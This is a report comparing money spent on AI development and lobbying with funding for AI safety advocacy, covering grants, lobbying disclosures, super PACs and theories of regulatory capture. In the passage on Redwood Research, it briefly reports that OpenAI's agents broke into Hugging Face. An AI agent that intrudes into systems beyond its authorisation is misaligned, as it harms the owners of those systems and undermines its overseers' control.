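# Money in the AI risk debate: the funding gap between AI safety advocacy and AI developers, and what it does to public argument and policy

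## Who pays for building AI and who pays for warning about it

Building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models takes data centres, specialised chips and highly paid researchers, and the companies that do it raise much of the money from investors who expect a profit. A far smaller set of organisations works on the dangers of AI: people using models for cyberattacks or weapons, models acting against their operators' wishes and, in the extreme case, humans losing control altogether. Most of these organisations depend on donations. Governments are now deciding how far to regulate AI, and both groups spend money to influence the decision. Some developers have also warned about the dangers. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study of AI lobbying for the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement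 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

### The money behind development

Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies and profit if they can later sell those shares for more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest recent example. Spark Capital led a $450 million investment round in 2023 that valued the company at $4.5 billion. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Menlo Ventures paid over $1 billion for a stake of nearly 1.5%, worth more than $20 billion at that valuation. Its existing fund could not cover the investment, so the firm raised $750 million from its own backers specifically for it.

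Large technology companies have more ways to gain. Amazon put its first $1.25 billion into Anthropic in September 2023, and Anthropic named Amazon its primary cloud provider at the same time, so part of what Anthropic spends returns to Amazon as sales. Weise (2026), in *Tech’s biggest companies will see a giant payday from Anthropic’s IPO*, writes that Amazon and Google get a shareholding, a demanding customer for their own chips and data centres, and a model to resell to their cloud clients. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the shareholdings alone at over $300 billion at the offering price. Microsoft made a similar investment in 2019, when it put $1 billion into OpenAI.

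Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They spend their investors' money and their own revenue, and expect to earn it back by selling access to the models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion in October 2026. A law that delays a release, forbids a use or adds legal liability could reduce developers' sales, cloud companies' rental income and the value of venture firms' shares in them, so investors and cloud companies have their own reasons to take part in AI politics.

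### The money behind the warnings

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform, so the total of over $1 billion in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers more than AI. It began making AI grants in 2015, at first to training programmes and young research centres. An early grant of $250,000 in 2019 went to a side project run by Stanford-affiliated students. That project became MATS, which now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 researchers each.

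Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has organised grant rounds since 2019. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Tallinn's own priorities are openly political: certificates for data centres, speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches. He and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies.

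The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, makes grants and runs campaigns in its own name. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made an unconditional gift, part of which now serves as an endowment, according to the institute's *Finances* page. The institute refuses donations from Big Tech.

Musk and Buterin are among the individual donors, and Anthropic's listing may add many more. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and many of its 5,300 employees will have shares to give or sell from spring 2027, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, WFTV). No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety rather than to other causes such as global health.

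### Four activities under one name

People use "AI safety" for work with quite different purposes, and any comparison with industry depends on which of it goes into the sum.

AI safety advocacy here means paid efforts to persuade the public or governments that advanced AI carries serious risks and needs limits. It excludes technical research, which tries to make models behave as intended or to catch them when they do not. Redwood Research does this technical work with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Redwood's grant should be compared with what developers spend on their own safety teams, not with what the industry spends on lobbying. The choice of comparison matters because the sums are large. Coefficient Giving's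 technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Policy research is harder to classify. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British group that has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, publishes research on rules that governments might adopt. Its papers may well change an official's mind, but a total based on US lobbying records would leave out nearly all of its budget, while a total of philanthropic grants would include all of it. Think-tank work that companies pay for raises the same problem.

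How well funded public campaigning looks depends on whether one counts income or wealth. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause the training of stronger models for six months. Its income that year was $624,714, including $600,000 from one person, which by itself would make it a minor charity. But it covered most of its shortfall with a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a conservative watchdog's site, values that gift at $665.8 million, which would make the institute one of the richest campaigners in the field.

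Electoral spending pays for advertisements and other help for or against candidates. Public First, a political network that favours stricter AI rules, put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterms by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The same article puts spending by Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, at $54 million or more. Looking only at elections would therefore make the advocates seem the richer side. Public First's electoral spending also has to be counted separately from its other funds, because Anthropic gave millions to its nonprofit arm on condition that none of it went to elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

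### How political money moves in the United States

Under American law, money meant to influence policy can take several routes. The table lists them from most to least transparent about who is paying.

| Channel | What the law allows | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed lobbying | Paid contact with members of Congress, their staff and senior officials, without a spending limit | Every quarter: the client, the lobbyists, the subjects, the bodies they contacted and a total sum |
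| Super PAC | Unlimited fundraising and election spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Regular reports that name donors of more than $200 and list payments |
| Advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying, and election work so long as it is not the main activity | A yearly tax return with totals, generally without donors' names |
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Research and education, limited lobbying, no support for or opposition to candidates | A yearly tax return with totals and grants; only private foundations must reveal their donors |

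Lobbying reports name the client but do not show how much it spent on each subject. A company gives one total, so the $10.1 million that Microsoft reported for 2025 covers all its lobbying, including AI. The forms do not record which lawmaker a lobbyist met or what the lobbyist asked for, and a person who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying does not have to register. Researchers therefore count people and clients instead of dollars. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the filings for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles and found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, a quarter of the federal total. That figure counts somebody who raised AI once the same as somebody who lobbied on nothing else. They also found 1,024 clients, while an OpenSecrets analysis, reprinted as Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found 774 organisations. Tanglis and O'Grady's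 wider search terms probably explain much of the difference.

Some influence doesn't appear in the lobbying data. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator. His consulting firm represents data-centre companies in rule-making at PJM, the body that runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states.

Super PAC reports identify donors more clearly. Leading the Future's filing for 2025 shows that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Their gifts account for $50 million of the $50.3 million it raised, according to figures published by NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Spending can be harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this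 broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting.

Donors to advocacy nonprofits mostly stay anonymous. Leading the Future has one such nonprofit, Build American AI, and gave it $5 million. These groups can run ads that praise or attack a candidate on AI. If a group avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to file its yearly tax return, according to NOTUS, although broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election require a separate report. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by its nonprofits. The filings of its three federal super PACs account for about $51 million of that, after subtracting transfers between them. Those filings do not show who gave or promised the other $74 million.

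Charities hold much of the money for AI safety, and they face the tightest limits on lobbying. Lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's work. A charity that wants a more definite rule can choose a sliding scale, which lets it use for lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 it spends and smaller shares after that, up to $1 million a year. It may use only a quarter of that allowance to urge the public to contact lawmakers. Nonpartisan research does not count towards the allowance. Private foundations are restricted further by a tax on lobbying that amounts to a ban in most cases. AI companies have no such ceiling. A donor who wants to fund large-scale lobbying for AI safety has to give to an advocacy nonprofit and forgo the tax deduction.

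### Regulatory capture and preemption

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that suits AI companies is evidence of capture only if the companies worked to bring it about and the public lost by it. Capture can increase regulation as well as reduce it. A large developer, for example, might welcome testing requirements that it can afford and a small competitor cannot. Critics of the AI industry tend to have weak or absent rules in mind when they speak of capture, while critics of the safety movement tend to mean additional rules.

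Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It became the main focus of AI lobbying because Congress has passed no broad AI law while states have begun to pass their own. Leading the Future backs candidates who want a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking state regulation. Two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025, with members of both parties opposed, and in December President Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order.

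### From small grants to rival political networks

In the mid-2010s, AI safety attracted little money and involved hardly any politics. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Philanthropic funding grew over the following years, with one setback in 2022, when the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a fund that had granted some $32 million to AI safety projects in a few months.

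AI lobbying grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About 1,300 lobbyists a year had reported working on AI since 2020; the number reached 2,210 in 2023 and kept rising. Lobbying income from AI hit a record in the last quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes preemption as a dominant subject throughout that year. By then the contest had spread to elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and followed the cryptocurrency industry's approach from the year before, which was to raise a very large fund, spend it against candidates who wanted rules the industry opposed, and reward allies in both parties. Public First started within months, with the stated aim of countering it.

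## How the budgets compare

Accurate figures can support very different views of how outmatched AI safety advocates are, depending on which spending is compared. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips (capital expenditure). Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in the same year, so the four companies spent nearly 1,170 times as much. The gap is far smaller in Washington, where corporate clients had about 4.6 times as many lobbyists working on AI as all other clients together. In the 2026 midterms, the pro-regulation network reported spending slightly more than its rival.

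### Building and renting computing power

The $410 billion comes from a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, after the companies' first-quarter results. The same count put their planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' forecasts each time they change. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. The October reduction came from Microsoft, which cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range.

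These totals are approximate. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026, while a Turkish financial site counts $496.7 billion (*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, 2026). The lower figure covers purchases of property and equipment, and the higher one probably also includes some leased equipment. The difference of more than $18 billion is about fifty times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

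Capital expenditure also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the four-company total omits other large builders. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025, up 160% in a year. It counts deals such as venture capital rounds in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total includes robotics and medical firms but excludes what Google and Meta spend on their models out of their own revenue. Adding this sum to the capital expenditure would count some money twice, because developers spend part of their investors'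 money on renting data centres from cloud companies.

The best available figure for the developers' budgets is their spending on computing power. Stanford HAI, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on it in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. Most of that went on rented capacity, and the figures exclude salaries.

### Grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are growing faster than any of these. They rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

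Very little of this is visibly for advocacy. The funder describes the totals as covering technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means training people and starting organisations. The grants it singles out fit that description:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, and its largest AI safety grant so far
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research
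- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress
- an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety

None of these organisations exists mainly to campaign, although Epoch AI's data appears in policy arguments. Coefficient Giving also works on policy and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington, but its published totals do not show how much it gives for advocacy.

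The technology companies report money they have spent, while Coefficient Giving reports commitments, some of which it will pay out over two or three years. A comparison for 2026 therefore somewhat overstates the safety side's spending that year.

Adding other funders is difficult because the sources of money overlap. FAR.AI, a technical research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its backers include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding donors' grants to groups' income would count that money twice. Another backer, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, so some of FAR.AI's income may have come from the developers' side of the comparison.

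### What the advocates have to spend

Figures for the groups that campaign are scarcer and less reliable. In spring 2026 MATS, the training programme, paid a contractor to find every AI safety organisation and determine or estimate its staff and yearly spending. The contractor published personal notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), before MATS released the survey. The notes put Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group founded by a former congressman, at 34 employees and "likely $20M+ annually", an outsider's estimate from public information. They also describe the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which had nine staff and ran a "six-figure advertising campaign" in 2025.

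The Future of Life Institute's income in 2023 was about a thirtieth of the estimate for Americans for Responsible Innovation, but the institute can spend more than that income because it received a cryptocurrency gift.

The contractor ran into several problems that will affect any total for the field. Some people held posts at three or four organisations at once, often because they had funded those organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative administers grants for other groups and works on many risks besides AI. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, puts perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort into AI risk, so it is hard to decide whether to count it as part of the field.

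Developers' own safety teams belong in a separate category because the companies control them. Their costs are part of general research budgets, and there is no public total. Spending probably differs a great deal between companies. According to the contractor's notes, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams". The comparison also depends on what counts as safety funding. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion in two years, with an estimated 50 employees and almost no public output. Counting that money as safety funding because of the company's name would add more than eight times Coefficient Giving's total for 2025.

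Government money should also be counted separately. Stanford HAI found about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024. That total covers AI of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the budgets of public bodies that test models for danger, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Lobbying fees and company filings

Of the dollar figures, those for lobbying come closest to measuring attempts to persuade officials. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

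Bloomberg Government searched lobbying reports for a long list of terms, including "robotics" and "smart glasses", and added up what outside firms earned from the clients whose reports matched. These fees can cover other subjects, which inflates the total, but the total also leaves out in-house lobbyists and the work of public relations firms. For example, TurbineOne, a defence AI company, works on its messaging with the firm Forbes Tate, which is not registered to lobby for it, so those fees are not in the lobbying reports.

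Fees to outside firms, which exclude in-house staff, were only about a third of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000, according to Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported total lobbying of $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI.

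Oprysko also cites a newer Bloomberg Government total of more than $53 million in AI lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. This does not fit the older series, because it implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record at the end of that year. The later analysis presumably used a broader definition or more complete filings. Both sets of figures show growth, but comparing the $53 million with the $130 million would not give a valid growth rate.

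Some of this money comes from organizations that don't build AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. By Bloomberg Government's count of outside firms, a songwriters' and publishers' society paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

Issue One, a political reform group, does the opposite, counting a fixed set of large companies whatever they lobby about. In *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), it found that 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year before. Fortune (2026), drawing on the group's first-quarter analysis, reports that Big Tech's lobbying has nearly doubled since 2020. Much of this lobbying concerns social media and children's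 safety online, especially at Meta, but a company can turn the same operation to AI when it wants to. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June, about ten times the entire staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The three developers with the clearest figures have been on different paths in 2026:

- Meta is the largest spender but has not been increasing. It reported $7.1 million in the first quarter, $5.99 million in the second and, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, $5.9 million in the third.
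- Anthropic rose from $1.6 million to $1.97 million and then $2.11 million. It had passed its total for all of 2025, $3.1 million, by the end of June, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted.
- OpenAI rose from $1 million to $1.2 million and then $1.53 million.

The third-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog POGO calculated the $7.5 million in that title, which also covers the chipmaker Nvidia, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The sums the three companies reported add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the others under the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare exactly, but it doesn't explain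 why the total is higher than the sum of the reported figures. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), relaying The Verge, gives nearly $6 million, and the lower total is safer to use.

### Counting lobbyists instead of dollars

Nine in ten of the 3,570 lobbyists whom Tanglis and O'Grady found for 2025 had mentioned AI, or a variation of the term, in their filings. A head count understates the activity because one lobbyist may work for several clients, so Public Citizen also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 1,672 pairs in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. Companies and corporate trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 2025 pairs (82%), and all other clients for 1,094 (18%). The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

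Neither share describes the AI safety debate very well. The 82% includes retailers, drug makers, hospitals, film companies and arms manufacturers. Many of them use AI or worry about it but don't build it, and some want stricter rules for developers. The 18% includes unions and universities, whose lobbyists may have been asking for research money. It also includes safety advocates, whose own share is unknown but was surely much lower than 18%.

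### The figures side by side

| What it measures | Amount | Source | What it leaves out or blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $410 billion (2025); $720–740 billion forecast (2026) | Financial Times count in Tom's Hardware; Fitzgerald | Omits other builders; includes assets unrelated to AI |
| Private investment in US AI companies | $285.9 billion (2025) | Stanford HAI | Omits what large companies spend from revenue; overlaps with the row above |
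| Computing costs of OpenAI and Anthropic | $16.3 billion and $6.8 billion (2025) | Stanford HAI | Omits salaries and other costs |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | $168 million (2024); $351 million (2025); over $1 billion expected (2026) | Coefficient Giving | Omits other donors; mostly research and training, some of it payable over several years |
| Budget of Americans for Responsible Innovation | Perhaps over $20 million a year (2026) | *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* | An estimate, for one group only |
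| Developers' own safety teams | No public total | None | Costs sit inside company research budgets |
| US public contracts and grants for AI | About $20.4 billion (2013–2024) | Stanford HAI | Covers AI of every kind, not the budgets of safety institutes |
| Outside lobbying fees linked to AI | Almost $130 million (2025); over $53 million (first quarter of 2026) | Bloomberg Government; Oprysko | Omits in-house lobbyists; the two totals probably use different methods |
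| Federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade groups | $41.8 million (first half of 2026) | Issue One | Includes subjects other than AI |
| Federal lobbying by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | $19.0 million, $5.7 million and $3.7 million (January to September 2026) | Axios; Issue One; Gold; Infobae | Omits advertising, grants and think-tank work |
| Lobbyist-client pairs on AI | 5,016 corporate, 1,094 other (2025) | Tanglis and O’Grady | Ignores fees, hours and what the client wanted |
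| Election spending | Over $63 million by Public First, $54 million or more by Leading the Future (2026) | NDTV Profit | Rests on what the networks reported about themselves |

### Working out the ratios

The gap is largest when capital expenditure is compared with safety grants. For 2025, capital expenditure of $410 billion was about 1,170 times the $351 million in grants. For 2026, the earlier plan of $725 billion is 725 times Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, and the October forecasts are 720 to 740 times that amount. The ratio will be lower if Coefficient Giving goes well past $1 billion. Fitzgerald writes that the $210 billion spent in the third quarter of 2026 equals 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. That implies roughly $250 billion for 2024, nearly 1,500 times Coefficient Giving's $168 million.

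The ratio of company spending to safety grants has roughly halved in two years, while the difference has almost tripled, from about $250 billion to about $730 billion. Both happened because the grants started so small. Coefficient Giving can nearly triple its giving by adding $650 million, while the four companies added more than $300 billion without doubling their spending. Writers can therefore quote the ratio to show that advocates are catching up, or the difference to show that they are falling behind.

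In lobbying, corporate pairs outnumber others by 5,016 to 1,094, or 4.6 to 1. Election budgets are nearly even, with $63 million on the side of stricter rules and $54 million on the other, or about 1.2 to 1. The election figures may change as outsiders check them. The Intercept counted about $59 million for the two networks combined, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which is about half of what the networks reported.

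Ratios can also make the safety side look dominant. Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 was 2.7 times what all the outside lobbying firms in Washington earned from AI. But that compares research grants with political work, which is no better than comparing political work with data centres. It might be fairer to compare one advocacy group with the developers it argues with. If the estimate for Americans for Responsible Innovation is right, the group spends more than three times the roughly $6 million that OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for federal lobbying in 2025. (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives OpenAI's share as nearly $3 million.) Even this comparison is uneven, because the group's budget covers research, press work and rent, most of which a company's lobbying report leaves out.

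### What a data-centre budget buys

Most capital expenditure pays for chips, buildings, power lines and cooling rather than persuasion. Meta spent $83.1 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Turkish count, and $19 million on federal lobbying. That is about $4,400 of property and equipment for each dollar of lobbying.

Data centre construction may still matter politically because it creates building work and some permanent jobs, and brings tax revenue to the places that host it. Google has committed $40 billion to Texas through 2027, according to Stanford HAI. A county that has planned its school budget around revenue from a data centre has a reason to oppose any rule that would slow the next one, and its representatives will hear its objections even if no company lobbies them. Government agencies and ordinary firms also become more dependent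 on a few companies as they build their work around those companies' models and servers.

But data centre construction is also unpopular. Oprysko reports that in a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area. Companies have had to spend more on lobbying partly because of this construction. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 lobbyists who named data centres in their filings in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, more than tripled its lobbying spending, from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

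A better reason to look at the large totals is that they measure what the companies stand to lose and how much they could spend. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies invested about $2.3 billion a day. One per cent of one day's investment would fund Americans for Responsible Innovation for a year. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during that quarter, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Even so, a company that is borrowing tens of billions for data centres can find another $20 million for lobbying. Doubt about whether more political spending would help, or fear of a backlash, is more likely to hold it back than a shortage of cash.

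Advocates have no such reserve, apart from a few donors with very large fortunes. This difference in what each side could spend is a reason to expect influence, but it doesn't measure that influence.

### "10,000 to 1" and "a year against a day"

Some popular comparisons claim a larger gap than the figures above show. One is that the world spends 10,000 times as much on building AI as on making it safe. The claim gives neither amount, but if $410 billion went to building AI in 2025, safety spending would have had to be $41 million. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than eight times that. Under the 2026 forecasts, safety spending would need to be about $73 million, and the grant to Resolution alone is twice that.

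The claim was closer to the truth in the field's early years. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI, including mergers and share offerings, at $53.7 billion in 2017, about 6,000 times the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of $9 million for AI safety that year. Counting only public advocacy as safety work could also produce a ratio of 10,000 to 1 today. Americans for Responsible Innovation may account for half of the $41 million needed for that ratio in 2025, and a few other groups could supply the rest. But the ratio would then compare spending on advocacy with spending on AI development, and leave out research on making AI safe.

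Another common claim is that safety groups spend in a year what the laboratories spend in a day. Whether this is true depends on which companies count as laboratories. OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 came to about $45 million a day and Anthropic's to about $19 million. Coefficient Giving's commitments for the year would have covered both for five and a half days, so on those figures the claim is wrong, though by less than a factor of six. Including salaries and other developers' costs would shorten the time. The claim is true of a single organisation such as FAR.AI, which collected $30 million in 2025, enough to pay for about 16 hours of OpenAI's computing. If "laboratories" means the four companies that build most of the data centres, the claim understates the gap. They invested about $1.1 billion a day in 2025, so they spent the equivalent of Coefficient Giving's yearly total in less than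 eight hours. Even the $1 billion expected for 2026 comes to about half a day of their investment.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is false if taken literally, because his own group bought advertising, Public First spent heavily on the midterms, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. It is more accurate as a description of lobbying, where companies account for 82% of lobbyist-client pairs and the advocates for only part of the remaining 18%.

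## The view that industry money distorts the debate

Public Citizen, Issue One and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, argue that the industry's wealth weakens warnings about AI and delays rules. Some academics agree. They reason that light regulation brings large gains to a few companies while the risks fall on everyone, so the companies organise more easily than the public does. The companies then spend money on staff, expertise and a constant presence in Washington. On this view, officials hear the companies' side more often as a result, and rules come late or weak. An opponent could accept some of these steps and reject others, since officials might hear mostly from companies and still pass a strict law.

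### Why companies organise more easily than the public

The first step comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who campaigns for a public benefit pays the full cost of campaigning but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and would get the same share if somebody else did the work. Most people therefore leave it to others, even when they want the result. A company with a great deal at stake, however, may find it worthwhile to pay for a whole campaign itself.

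In an invented example, a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion a year each and be worth $20 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain $6.6 billion a year and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule would be worth having. Each company could still sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to stop it, while no citizen would have a financial reason to spend more than $20 a year to support it. Extreme risks from AI make the imbalance worse, because the harm is uncertain and much of it would fall on people who cannot vote in American elections.

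Olson's reasoning could explain why, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out, Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026 despite years of polls showing that the public wanted it to.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the organised interests are all on one side. It lists other groups whose income AI threatens, including schools, the healthcare industry, financial firms, lawyers and media companies. These groups are also well organised and could use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition, which might lead to too much regulation.

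Supporters of the first step can reply that these groups want protection for their own trades. A record label has good reason to lobby on copyright, but little reason to lobby on the risk of humans losing control of an AI system. If so, Olson's logic predicts hard-fought battles over copyright and professional licensing, and neglect of the risks that everyone shares. The neglect need not be complete, because Olson recognised that one member of a group may care enough to pay for a shared benefit alone. A few very rich donors do roughly that for AI safety.

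### Staff and access

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied how companies turn their resources into influence. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British policy organisations. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

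Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence on academia in ten and control of information in nine. These counts show how many experts thought a method important, not how much it changed any law. The researchers found the interviewees partly through searches and referrals, and showing them a list probably led some to name methods they would not have raised themselves.

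Advocacy here means direct contact with officials, such as private meetings, dinners and panels. One interviewee said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub. Trade associations also generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, according to the congressional staffer, and other interviewees said the largest members have the most control over an association's position. Officials may then mistake that position for the whole industry's view. A company can therefore support regulation in its own name while its membership fees help pay for lobbying against it.

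Companies also hire people who already know the officials. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Tanglis and O'Grady note that the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group launched in November 2025 whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil, has a former senator and a former House member as co-chairs. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in AI. Two thought the moves were not yet a major problem, while others expected them to become one once regulators had rules to enforce.

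Tanglis and O'Grady go furthest in linking lobbying to policy results, writing that the surge in AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their own figures make this hard to establish, because AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022 and Congress passed no broad AI law in those years either. Lobbyists also tend to get involved when lawmakers start to consider a subject, so the surge may partly be a response to proposed rules.

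The companies also want different things. Software and services firms accounted for only 30% of the corporate lobbyists in Tanglis and O'Grady's count. They answer that lawmakers hear almost entirely from corporations, whatever the sector, since 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists were companies or their trade groups. That supports the claim that officials hear far more from business than from anyone else, but it does not show that they hear mainly from opponents of AI safety rules.

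### What officials hear about

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions officials discuss and which answers seem reasonable. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would lose the United States an "AI arms race" with China, or presenting safety and innovation as a trade-off. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer described another tactic, keeping the discussion on technical details. The staffer compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, where the other side knows more and can always produce new numbers.

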